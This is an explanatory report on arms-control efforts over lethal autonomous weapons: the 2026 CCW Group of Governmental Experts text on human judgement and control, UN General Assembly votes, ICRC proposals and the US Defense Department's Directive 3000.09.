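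All five countries border Russia, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland cited its border with Russia, which is about 1,340 kilometres long. It had joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed around a million mines, which it would have to replace to regain the same defence.

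Ukraine, also a member, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a member that withdraws during a war remains bound until the war ends. The drafters foresaw that governments would want mines most during a war, but this rule cannot force a government under invasion to comply.

Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty have kept their promise, and around 160 states remain in it. But most of them do not expect to fight a large neighbour that uses mines. The members that left were among those for which giving up mines carried the greatest military risk. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would put the same countries in a similar position, and Ukraine relies on drones far more than it ever relied on mines.

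### Did the bans restrain states that never joined?

Defenders of these treaties reply that a ban can make a weapon disreputable even in countries that have not joined. As evidence, Kahn notes that many arms makers stopped producing mines and that in 2014 the US government promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

The American record gives this reply some support. The United States last used such mines in large numbers in 1991, before the treaty existed, so the treaty cannot have started that restraint, though it may have prolonged it. The Trump administration dropped the pledge in 2020. The Biden administration restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

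The evidence on manufacturers is better. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, produced a bomb whose submunitions searched for vehicles by themselves. In 2016 it announced that it would stop making cluster munitions, and said that the political environment had made export approvals hard to get. But Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, have both used the weapons since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine since 2023. Disapproval seems to deter companies, and armies that have alternatives, but not governments that think they may lose a war.

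This kind of pressure would be less effective against makers of autonomous drones. A large arms company may abandon an unpopular product to protect its reputation and foreign sales, but a small workshop that supplies a single army at war has little reason to, particularly if the banned feature is a software setting.

### What the General Assembly has voted for

The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, has discussed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. Computer Weekly notes that these resolutions do not bind states, unlike those of the Security Council.

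The requests have become more demanding. The first resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* reported that the second ordered informal talks in New York. The third called on the CCW to finish its set of elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Anews reports that the ICRC read the October 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

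| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Includes Israel, Russia and the United States | Includes China |

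Small changes in these totals mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on an online forum, attributes the rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 to five more states, among them Botswana and Grenada, recording a vote in favour. Support has stayed roughly level while the requests have become stronger, which is encouraging for supporters of a treaty. The loss of the United States, which voted for the first two resolutions, is a setback for them.

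The New York talks on 12 and 13 May 2025 were open to every UN member, including more than 60 states outside the Convention, unlike the CCW sessions. They could also cover subjects that the CCW leaves out, such as police use of autonomous weapons, which Kahn reports is a serious concern for Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. But delegates had only two days and no mandate to draft a treaty. The resolution that followed sent the work back to the CCW, so the Assembly has put pressure on the Geneva talks but has not replaced them.

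### What campaigners propose after November 2026

On the day the review conference ended, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". His statement, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), does not name the assembly. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), written before the conference, treats the choice of forum as less important than starting. It calls for year-long negotiations, and for willing states to go ahead without the others if necessary.

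Tariq Rauf, a former verification official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects governments to wait. He thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Their decision will depend on the work of 2027 and 2028 and on their political will.

Enough countries support a treaty to begin negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour of a binding instrument, and more than 70 that accept the Geneva text as a basis for negotiations. By comparison, the Oslo declaration that launched the cluster munitions treaty had 46 supporters. Of the countries that accept the Geneva text, 66 belong to the CCW, one more than the majority needed to call a negotiating conference under Article 8. But Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements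 work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes a September 2025 statement in which 42 of these countries said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW", and some of them might not help to convene a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States.

A process outside the CCW also needs a host. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who campaigns for a ban, told Kahn in 2021 that hosting could cost one country millions of dollars. At the time, campaigners hoped that New Zealand, Norway, Germany or the Netherlands would volunteer. Of the four, only New Zealand joined the proposal for negotiations in 2026. Leadership could also come from Latin America and the Caribbean, where more than 30 countries called for urgent negotiations in February 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024).

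States negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at UN conferences that required consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia never joined and the United States signed without ratifying, but China joined in 2020. If the CCW produces a good draft by 2028 and a few states then block it, supporters could also take that draft to the General Assembly. This would not help them if their opponents had already weakened the draft.

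Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested a narrower ban in 2021. It would cover only small autonomous weapons designed mainly to target people, which terrorists could use for mass murder or assassination, and leave out larger systems that attack ships, tanks or buildings. They hoped the major powers would accept this ban as those powers had accepted the laser protocol. Sharkey called it a fringe view, because large autonomous aircraft can kill civilians too. It has also become harder to persuade armies to accept the proposal, since small, cheap drones are now central to the war in Ukraine.

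The two treaties negotiated outside the CCW suggest roughly how much time another forum would save. The Mine Ban Treaty entered into force 29 months after its process began, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions after 41. At those speeds, a process launched in January 2027 would produce binding rules between June 2029 and June 2030. A CCW protocol adopted in November 2028 would probably enter into force between June and November 2031, so leaving the CCW in January 2027 would save between one and two and a half years. If supporters instead waited for the CCW to fail and left in December 2028, their treaty would enter into force between May 2031 and May 2032. Waiting would delay their treaty by about two years if the CCW fails, but it keeps a chance that some of the states with the most advanced weapons will join a CCW protocol.

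## What 128 states agreed on human control in September 2026

Wherever states negotiate, they will probably start from the elements the GGE adopted in September 2026. These include the first description of autonomous weapons that all 128 CCW members have accepted, along with prohibitions, a passage on human control, and measures on testing and accountability. The elements are not binding, although the GGE is to develop an instrument under the two-year mandate that A News reported in November. The official date of adoption is 4 September because the chair, Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock that evening, but delegations finished in the early hours of the 5th.

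Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026) reported on 6 September that the UN had not published the document. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists it as the group's final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The draft wording quoted below comes from the 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Evidence of later changes comes from the UN's automatic transcripts of the last week of talks, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which discusses the July draft, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which summarises the adopted version. Together, these sources show most of the changes but not the full final text.

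### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Identifying means recognising an object as, say, a tank, selecting means choosing that tank as the target, and engaging means attacking it.

Because "and" joins the verbs, a system that performs only two of the tasks falls outside the description. Earlier drafts had said "identify and/or select", which covered more systems. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records that delegations were still discussing the ICRC's wording for these functions on the last day of the September 2025 session. Because of the verb "identify", an army could claim that the officer who loaded a tank profile had already identified the targets and that the machine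 only selected among them. The December draft blocks this argument with a sub-paragraph that counts a system as autonomous even if a person sets the parameters of its targets.

By the last week the description, now paragraph 25, covered any system that "is capable of" these tasks. Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch explained for the record, in a statement the United Nations transcribed, that the GGE had considered but not adopted proposals to make the description depend on a system's purpose or primary function. A state therefore cannot exempt an air-defence battery by saying its purpose is to protect a base. Under this description, a Patriot battery is an autonomous weapon system because it has an automatic mode, arguably even on a day when its crew authorises every shot.

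In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets, and the system identifies which objects belong to it and attacks them, the system is autonomous.

Suppose an officer watching live video sees six armoured vehicles halted at a crossroads and marks all six. She launches six munitions that can follow marked vehicles but cannot search for others. The description does not cover this system because the officer chose the group of targets, even though software decides which munition hits which vehicle. It would cover munitions sent to attack any armoured vehicles they find in the surrounding district.

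The two explanations conflict when one munition can both search for targets and attack ones already marked. Its ability to search means it fits the description, but its use against six marked vehicles seems to exclude it. In den Bosch said only that delegates should read the sentences together and consistently. The conflict matters for drones like those in Ukraine, where an update can add a search function to a drone that previously only followed a pilot's mark. If a drone's legal category depends on what it can do, the update changes that category at once, even if pilots never use the new function. If the category depends on how the drone is used, an army can own thousands of them and say that none is an autonomous weapon until somebody switches the function on.

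It is also unclear how long a group counts as specific. If the six vehicles drive off before the munitions arrive, the software has to find them again. If it can't tell those six from others of the same type, it is searching for a class of vehicle rather than that specific group.

### What the text forbids

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The December draft forbids the use of autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also forbids using autonomous weapons to attack civilians. The most useful prohibition for designers, paragraph 32 in the July draft, covers weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It seems to have survived, since in den Bosch did not list it among his changes on 3 September, and the next day Turkey still referred to a paragraph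 32 that sounded binding.

Under a further paragraph, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations, according to that day's transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers. Ukraine had asked the day before whether the paragraph was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction.

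The remaining prohibitions cover only use, while the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers also forbids transfers. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol must still review new weapons, but the United States, Israel and Turkey have not joined it.

### How "human" moved to second place

The December draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. By July the draft had dropped "context-appropriate" and said that the control need not be constant or direct. During the last week, a separate paragraph listed what people had to consider, including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Sri Lanka objected that armies could invoke the context to lower the required level of control. Canada wanted to keep the reference because people need to judge how much control a situation requires.

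In den Bosch then proposed reversing the nouns, to "control and human judgement". Delegates spent much of 1 September on the change, according to that day's transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Human" had applied to both nouns, but in the new order it applies only to "judgement", which leaves room for control by something else. Pakistan feared that a state could read the phrase as letting a machine control itself. Finland gave that fear some basis by saying that a system's "onboard intelligence and self-control" could abort an attack.

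Britain supported the new order and argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. A limit set in software also controls a weapon, although a person has to decide where that limit lies. Israel thought the old phrase could lead readers to expect continuous supervision. Australia and Singapore also backed the change, while Norway, China and Sri Lanka preferred the original. Belgium said it had started from "meaningful human control" and had already accepted "human judgement and control" as a compromise.

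The proposal's next sentence, which mattered more in practice, said that people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from the anticipated effects of the attack that the use will be lawful. Israel objected that this might require a human determination for each use. Norway and Pakistan had the opposite objection, that a state could make the determination before launch and then have no means of acting on it. Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation.

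Singapore replied that nobody could do this in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, and Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can recall it. These are fair objections to a duty of constant intervention, but they don't address Norway's narrower point that existing law requires attackers to take constant care and to reassess when circumstances change. If the law requires a new judgement during an attack, the people making that judgement need a way to apply it to the weapon. Norway's amendment to the Irish proposal kept the requirement that people be able to do this, and added that it includes cases where changing circumstances require a reassessment.

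The adopted text kept the reversed phrase. In den Bosch told a meeting the following week that the text specifies how people exercise control and judgement, according to a UN transcript, but his summary does not show how the text settled the dispute between Israel, Ireland and Norway. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement.

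### The late changes and who wanted them

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. Other states also pushed for changes in the open debates, and some of the changes had supporters among states that favour a treaty. Much of the bargaining took place in informal evening sessions, so the table covers only positions that states took in public.

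| Subject | States that wanted less | States and organisations that wanted more | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of "human judgement and control" | Israel, Britain and Australia supported the reversal | China, Norway, Pakistan and Sri Lanka preferred the original | Reversed |
| Limit on the number of attacks | Denmark welcomed the deletion | ICRC, Nigeria and Norway wanted it back | Removed by 1 September; probably not restored |
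| Limits on area and duration | China wanted to delete them; Israel wanted them only as examples | ICRC wanted them as a minimum | Probably kept, without figures |
| Restriction to military targets | No state named in the September debate | ICRC wanted "military objectives by nature" | Gone by July |
| Ban on making and transferring unlawful systems | Delegations that rejected "shall" | Austria, Belgium and Brazil | Deleted on 3 September |
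| Ethical considerations | Israel wanted to delete the passage | Cameroon wanted ethical risks considered | Deleted |
| Law that applies | Israel wanted IHL alone; the United States proposed a phrase from the CCW | Bangladesh, Pakistan and Panama wanted international law in general | Narrowed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Britain wanted to drop "traceable" | Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted the terms kept | All deleted |

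Accounts differ on which law the final version applies. Human Rights Watch says it narrows the applicable law to international humanitarian law. In den Bosch's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", the American phrase. Norway understood this phrase to include human rights law where that law applies in war, so the final version may exclude less than Human Rights Watch suggests.

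On the morning of 3 September the set of elements ran from paragraph 25 to paragraph 47. The next day Turkey placed the report's recommendations in paragraph 46, so at least two of the 23 paragraphs had been cut in the final stage. One was probably the closing paragraph, because Human Rights Watch lists among the deletions its request that states take the rules into account when they design and develop weapons. This deletion matters to engineers because they have to build in a boundary, a timer or an abort command long before an officer can use it.

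### A list of duties or a menu?

The December draft lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. They should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, and make sure it can be deactivated in time or can destroy or disable itself.

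States disagreed about whether an army must take all of these measures. The ICRC said that each is necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary, and noted that the measures already lack specific thresholds. Canada, Israel and Australia treated them as examples to use where the circumstances require. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence as a solution because it did not say whether the list was mandatory or optional. That ambiguity helped to produce agreement, but designers must still decide whether to include a measure such as a data link.

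The United States asked for more than campaigners' criticism might suggest. It told the meeting that the rules on attacks always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. The draft said only that people can limit a weapon's effects, and the United States wanted it to say that they need to. But it wanted to require the means to cancel an attack or deactivate the weapon only "to the extent feasible".

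Feasibility is a normal concept in IHL and makes sense for a missile that hits its target four seconds after launch. With autonomous weapons, feasibility also depends on earlier purchases. An army that buys a munition without a data link can truthfully say that its officers could not feasibly cancel the attack. The qualification works as a safeguard only if somebody also asks whether a link was feasible when the army chose the design.

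### Testing, records and accountability

The December draft of the 2026 text did not include the terms "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" and "traceable". By July they were in a paragraph on how autonomous weapons function, but they were gone by 5 September.

In a 2 September debate transcribed by the United Nations, Mexico, Peru and Spain supported the paragraph. Ukraine, which uses more military drones than almost any other country, called the demand for predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user of such a weapon wants both. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Britain thought readers would misunderstand "traceable", which engineers use to mean that the data and logic behind an output can be reconstructed. A diplomat may think it means that an attack can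 be traced to a responsible person.

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which spoke together as observers, proposed a way to keep the substance of predictability, reliability and traceability if states rejected those words. They argued that the prohibition in paragraph 32 already covers predictability, because a weapon is predictable if people can anticipate its effects. Tests and checks for bias in the data cover much of reliability. The rest of the text covered traceability least, so they proposed that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned. No account of the final text mentions such a duty.

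The adopted text requires instead that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. In den Bosch had changed an earlier version because a state can give people the means to understand a system but cannot ensure that they do. The change is reasonable for training manuals, but it makes the requirement a weaker test of the weapon, because a weapon whose detector behaves erratically in fog could still meet it if the manual explains the problem clearly.

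The December draft also asks states to test weapons in realistic simulations, to reduce automation bias and bias in data, and to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks targets. It says that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and it asks for understandable interfaces, training and effective internal investigations. On 3 September, In den Bosch cut the paragraph on investigations to its essentials so that it would not interfere in states' internal affairs. Even under the fuller version, an army would have investigated itself and would not have had to report to anyone outside it.

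### Turkey's reading

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It read each "must" as a reminder of a state's existing duties. On that reading, the paragraph on legal reviews would not oblige a country outside the First Additional Protocol, such as Turkey, to conduct them. Turkey also denied that accepting the text meant accepting its contents as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, and said that nothing in the text requires states to share source code.

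Most delegations would accept the point about constant control. Norway and Bulgaria said the same, though they wanted stronger wording, and the ICRC agreed that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. Sri Lanka was unusual in arguing that a responsible chain of command requires real-time control.

The more important disagreement is about what existing law requires. The ICRC also denies that it is asking for a new standard, but it says that the present rules require users to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack. On that view, an officer who cannot do so is already breaking the law, and the text restates her obligation. Turkey's statement leaves each state to work out its own obligations. It cannot change what other states agreed to, but the adopted text has no legal force of its own. Its value therefore depends on what governments can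 later say that everyone accepted, and they cannot say that Turkey accepted anything new on legal reviews.

### A search for armoured vehicles

Suppose a commander wants to send a loitering munition to spend 40 minutes searching 20 square kilometres for armoured vehicles. The munition has a camera, software trained to detect such vehicles, and one warhead. It fits the description because the commander chooses the type of target and the software finds the individual targets. If her army decided to follow the text, she and the designer would have roughly these tasks, based on the measures that seem to remain in it.

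| Part of the text | Designer | Commander | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can anticipate and limit the effects | Measure how often the detector mistakes tractors, lorries or ambulances for armour | Find out which civilian and medical vehicles use the area | The acceptable rate of false matches |
| Limits on targets, area and duration | Build in a list of target classes, a boundary and a timer | Set all three for this attack | Any maximum |
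| No material change to the mission without a person | Lock the settings at launch | Authorise any change | Which changes are material, and who may authorise them |
| Deactivation | Provide an abort command, or a mechanism that disables the munition | Decide when to abort | Whether the munition must abort if it loses its link |
| Testing and understanding | Run trials in realistic conditions and explain the results | Know where the detector fails, and use trained operators | How closely the trials must match the real area |
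| Legal review | Give the reviewers the test data | Stay within the uses they approved | When an update needs a new review |
| Accountability | Build an interface that operators can understand | Answer for the attack | Whether anyone must keep a log |

Turkey reads the third row, paragraph 36(d) in the final numbering, as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised. On that reading, the munition could change course to avoid gunfire but could not extend its own search to a neighbouring valley. Belgium had asked for the words "a human operating the system" because it worried that "a human" might be anyone, including a manufacturer's employee approving a change from an office.

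The text puts area and duration side by side without saying how they interact, and for this munition duration matters far more. If the search area is a circle of radius *r*, a vehicle moving at speed *v* can enter it within time *t* from anywhere inside an area of

A = π × (r + v × t)²

A circle of 20 square kilometres has a radius of about 2.5 kilometres. At 30 km/h a vehicle covers 20 kilometres in 40 minutes, so vehicles from an area of about 1,600 square kilometres could cross the munition's path. The real figure is smaller because roads are not straight, but the commander still has to think about traffic far beyond the boundary on her map. Cutting the search to ten minutes would reduce the 1,600 square kilometres by almost 90%, while halving the search area would reduce it by only about 6%.

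Two commanders could carry out very different attacks and both claim to follow the text. One checks the area with a reconnaissance drone just before launch, watches the munition's video and keeps an abort command ready. The other relies on a map that staff officers approved the day before and orders the launch of a munition that has no communications link. She can say that she exercised control indirectly. Israel told the September meeting that people may exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating parameters and the planning of a mission. If refugees then entered the area, Norway would reply that she had no way to reassess the attack. Unless the final wording on human judgement is closer to Norway's proposal than to Israel's, neither side could settle the dispute by citing the text.

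### The two rules the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two further rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the Mine Ban Treaty. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

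The ICRC supports the first rule because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Those at risk include civilians, the wounded, the sick, and soldiers trying to surrender, whose status can change with a gesture. The ICRC also warns that police might acquire such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups or criminals could also obtain or modify them.

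The argument for the second rule is that some targets can quickly gain or lose military status. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries soldiers but not once it returns to civilian service, and a munition that recognises the bus cannot tell who is aboard. A tank remains a military object all day, so a decision the commander made 40 minutes earlier is much more likely to be right at the moment of impact. The ICRC says earlier drafts contained this restriction and cites the December version, but that version uses only the phrase "military objects", which is looser and could include the bus.

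Both rules would allow the search for armoured vehicles. The first would forbid the same munition with a detector trained on people, and the second would forbid sending it after civilian lorries carrying ammunition. The second restriction would matter militarily, because armies depend on such lorries. The rules would not prevent every error. A detector may mistake an armoured ambulance for a troop carrier, or the munition may attack a tank whose crew is surrendering, so the ICRC claims only that the risk would be significantly lower.

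Their main practical advantage is that they are easier to apply than a duty to anticipate effects. An army has to run trials, set a threshold and debate both to decide whether a munition's effects are predictable enough. A reviewer checking whether its software is allowed to attack people or buses can start with the list of target classes.

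## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

American policy distinguished specific groups of targets from classes of targets before the Geneva text did. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets the conditions under which the armed services may develop, buy and use weapons that select targets by themselves. It is an internal order rather than a law, but American engineers and buyers have to follow it. It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

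### Whether the 2023 text still applies

The department first issued the directive in November 2012. The January 2023 edition was the first major update, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly because the department added ethical principles for AI and a flow chart of the review process, as Breaking Defense reported in *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). The new edition also dropped the word "human" from the definition of an autonomous weapon. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to weapons that act without further intervention by "a human operator", while the new one says "an operator". A similar change took up much of a day in Geneva, but this one has no effect because the American glossary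 defines an operator as a person.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and requires a review every year after that. In late July Just Security still described the update as "pending". It is unconfirmed whether the department has since issued it. Unless it has, the 2023 text still applies.

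The memorandum leaves the new wording to the department, but the update has to fit a policy of both eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and keeping AI systems reliable and controllable, two aims that may conflict. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so an army could meet the definition without anyone approving individual targets.

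### What engineers have to build and test

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it does not define "appropriate". Its other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. The interface must show trained operators which actions they perform and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must also be able to audit and explain them.

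In this respect the directive is stricter than the text that states adopted in Geneva, which no longer contained the words "explainable" and "traceable" or the closing paragraph on design and development.

Testers must try the hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. They must test again after later changes to check that these have not weakened critical safety features. The testing should give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as intended. The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds.

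A rough calculation shows how demanding even a modest threshold would be. If a weapon attacks no wrong target in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below *p* when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To show an error rate below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a mistake. If the software changed every month and each change affected target recognition, they would need about 3,600 trials a year. The directive encourages simulation, which can supply many of these trials, but only if the simulated tanks and tractors resemble real ones. The office that oversees operational testing may also have fewer staff. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

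### Two reviews and a waiver

Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

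Before development, reviewers verify that the design allows human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the service has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need trial results showing that crews can use the weapon lawfully and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers must also have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way units use the weapon.

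In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive these reviews. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon, build a usable interface and review its legality. But the waiver has no time limit, and outsiders may never learn of it because the directive does not require anyone to announce it.

### One munition in several designs

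Suppose the US Army wants the loitering munition from the Geneva example, which spends 40 minutes searching 20 square kilometres for armoured vehicles. The munition is also autonomous under the directive because it searches for a class of target, so it needs both reviews. Its designers could avoid the reviews by changing what the munition does or what it is for.

| Design or use | Category | Senior review |
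|---|---|---|
| An operator marks a tank on video, and the munition homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The munition locks on after launch, and the crew times the launch so that its seeker will probably see only the chosen tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The munition searches the area for any armoured vehicle | Autonomous | Yes |
| It does the same while an operator watches and can abort | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
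| It protects a staffed base from a sudden drone attack, and an operator can abort | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| It protects the base by attacking enemy soldiers, and an operator can abort | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |

A weapon that an operator supervises and can stop is exempt from review only if it is used in defence and attacks only objects. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are exempt even without supervision. The directive allows autonomous weapons to target people, which the ICRC wants to prohibit, but requires senior approval for them.

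The defensive exemption makes sense when missiles arrive faster than a crew can judge them. But it treats an aircraft as an object even with people aboard, and it would probably cover Patriot in automatic mode. The best-documented cases of an automated weapon killing friendly forces involve Patriot batteries.

A second, broader defensive exemption covers supervised weapons that attack objects to defend drones or uncrewed vessels, whether or not they are intercepting an incoming attack. The Army could arguably send the munition to hunt armoured anti-aircraft guns ahead of a drone raid, call this defence of the drones, and skip the senior review.

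Suppose the Army buys the version that only follows marked tanks, and a later update lets it search. The update makes it an autonomous weapon, so it needs both reviews. Once officials approve the searching version, the Army needs new approval only if a change to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures goes substantially beyond what they approved. The Army first judges whether a change is substantial. It can ask a working group of officials for advice, but does not have to.

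The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon *can* do, but its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether any of their modes is *intended* to work autonomously. A munition with an unused search function could therefore count as autonomous and still escape review. The directive forbids commanders to use it to search without approval, but this safeguard works only if they know what the software can do and obey the rule.

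The directive excludes some systems, including mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, a department official, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department already had separate policies for cyber systems and saw no need to add another. The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which seems to exclude targeting software such as Maven. If the department accepted CSIS's view that such software is itself a weapon system, engineers would have to meet the directive's requirements for the tools that propose targets as well as for the munitions that hit them.

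### Why the rule refers to judgment

The directive requires designers to make human judgement possible. Those who use the weapon must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but they may exercise their judgement before launch. An officer who chooses the area, the time limit and the type of vehicle has made a decision about the use of force, even if she never sees the vehicle the munition hits. Requiring her to approve each target would have ruled out the whole category of weapons the directive was written to regulate.

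The directive refers to "judgment" rather than "control" without explaining why. The United States gave its reasons in a 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, written for the Geneva talks. The paper argued that an operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgment if he pressed a button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike. It added that an attack under manual control could even be less accurate than one using a munition that steers itself. The directive uses the word "appropriate" so that the required judgment can vary with the weapon and the battlefield.

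The officers' account of Lavender supports the first part of this argument. They had full control over whether to approve a target but, by their own description, used almost no judgement. An officer can also have judgement without control, which worried Norway in Geneva. If refugees enter the search area, she may be unable to act on her judgement. The directive's rule on time and area does not help, because the munition is still within both limits.

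One of the directive's ethical principles for AI comes closer to requiring control. Engineers must make it possible to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". The principle doesn't specify that a person must do this, so an automatic shutdown might satisfy it. It also doesn't clearly cover the refugees, since the munition would be behaving as its designers intended.

Pentagon officials have sometimes described limits that the directive does not contain. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, quotes one official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The same story reports that in April 2026 the military approved targeting guidance that describes a future in which AI starts actions while people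 monitor it, and that raises the possibility of "completely autonomous systems".

### Buying at speed

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, seven months after she approved the new directive. The programme was to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described the technological and personnel challenges as immense. Two years later, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. The department passed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

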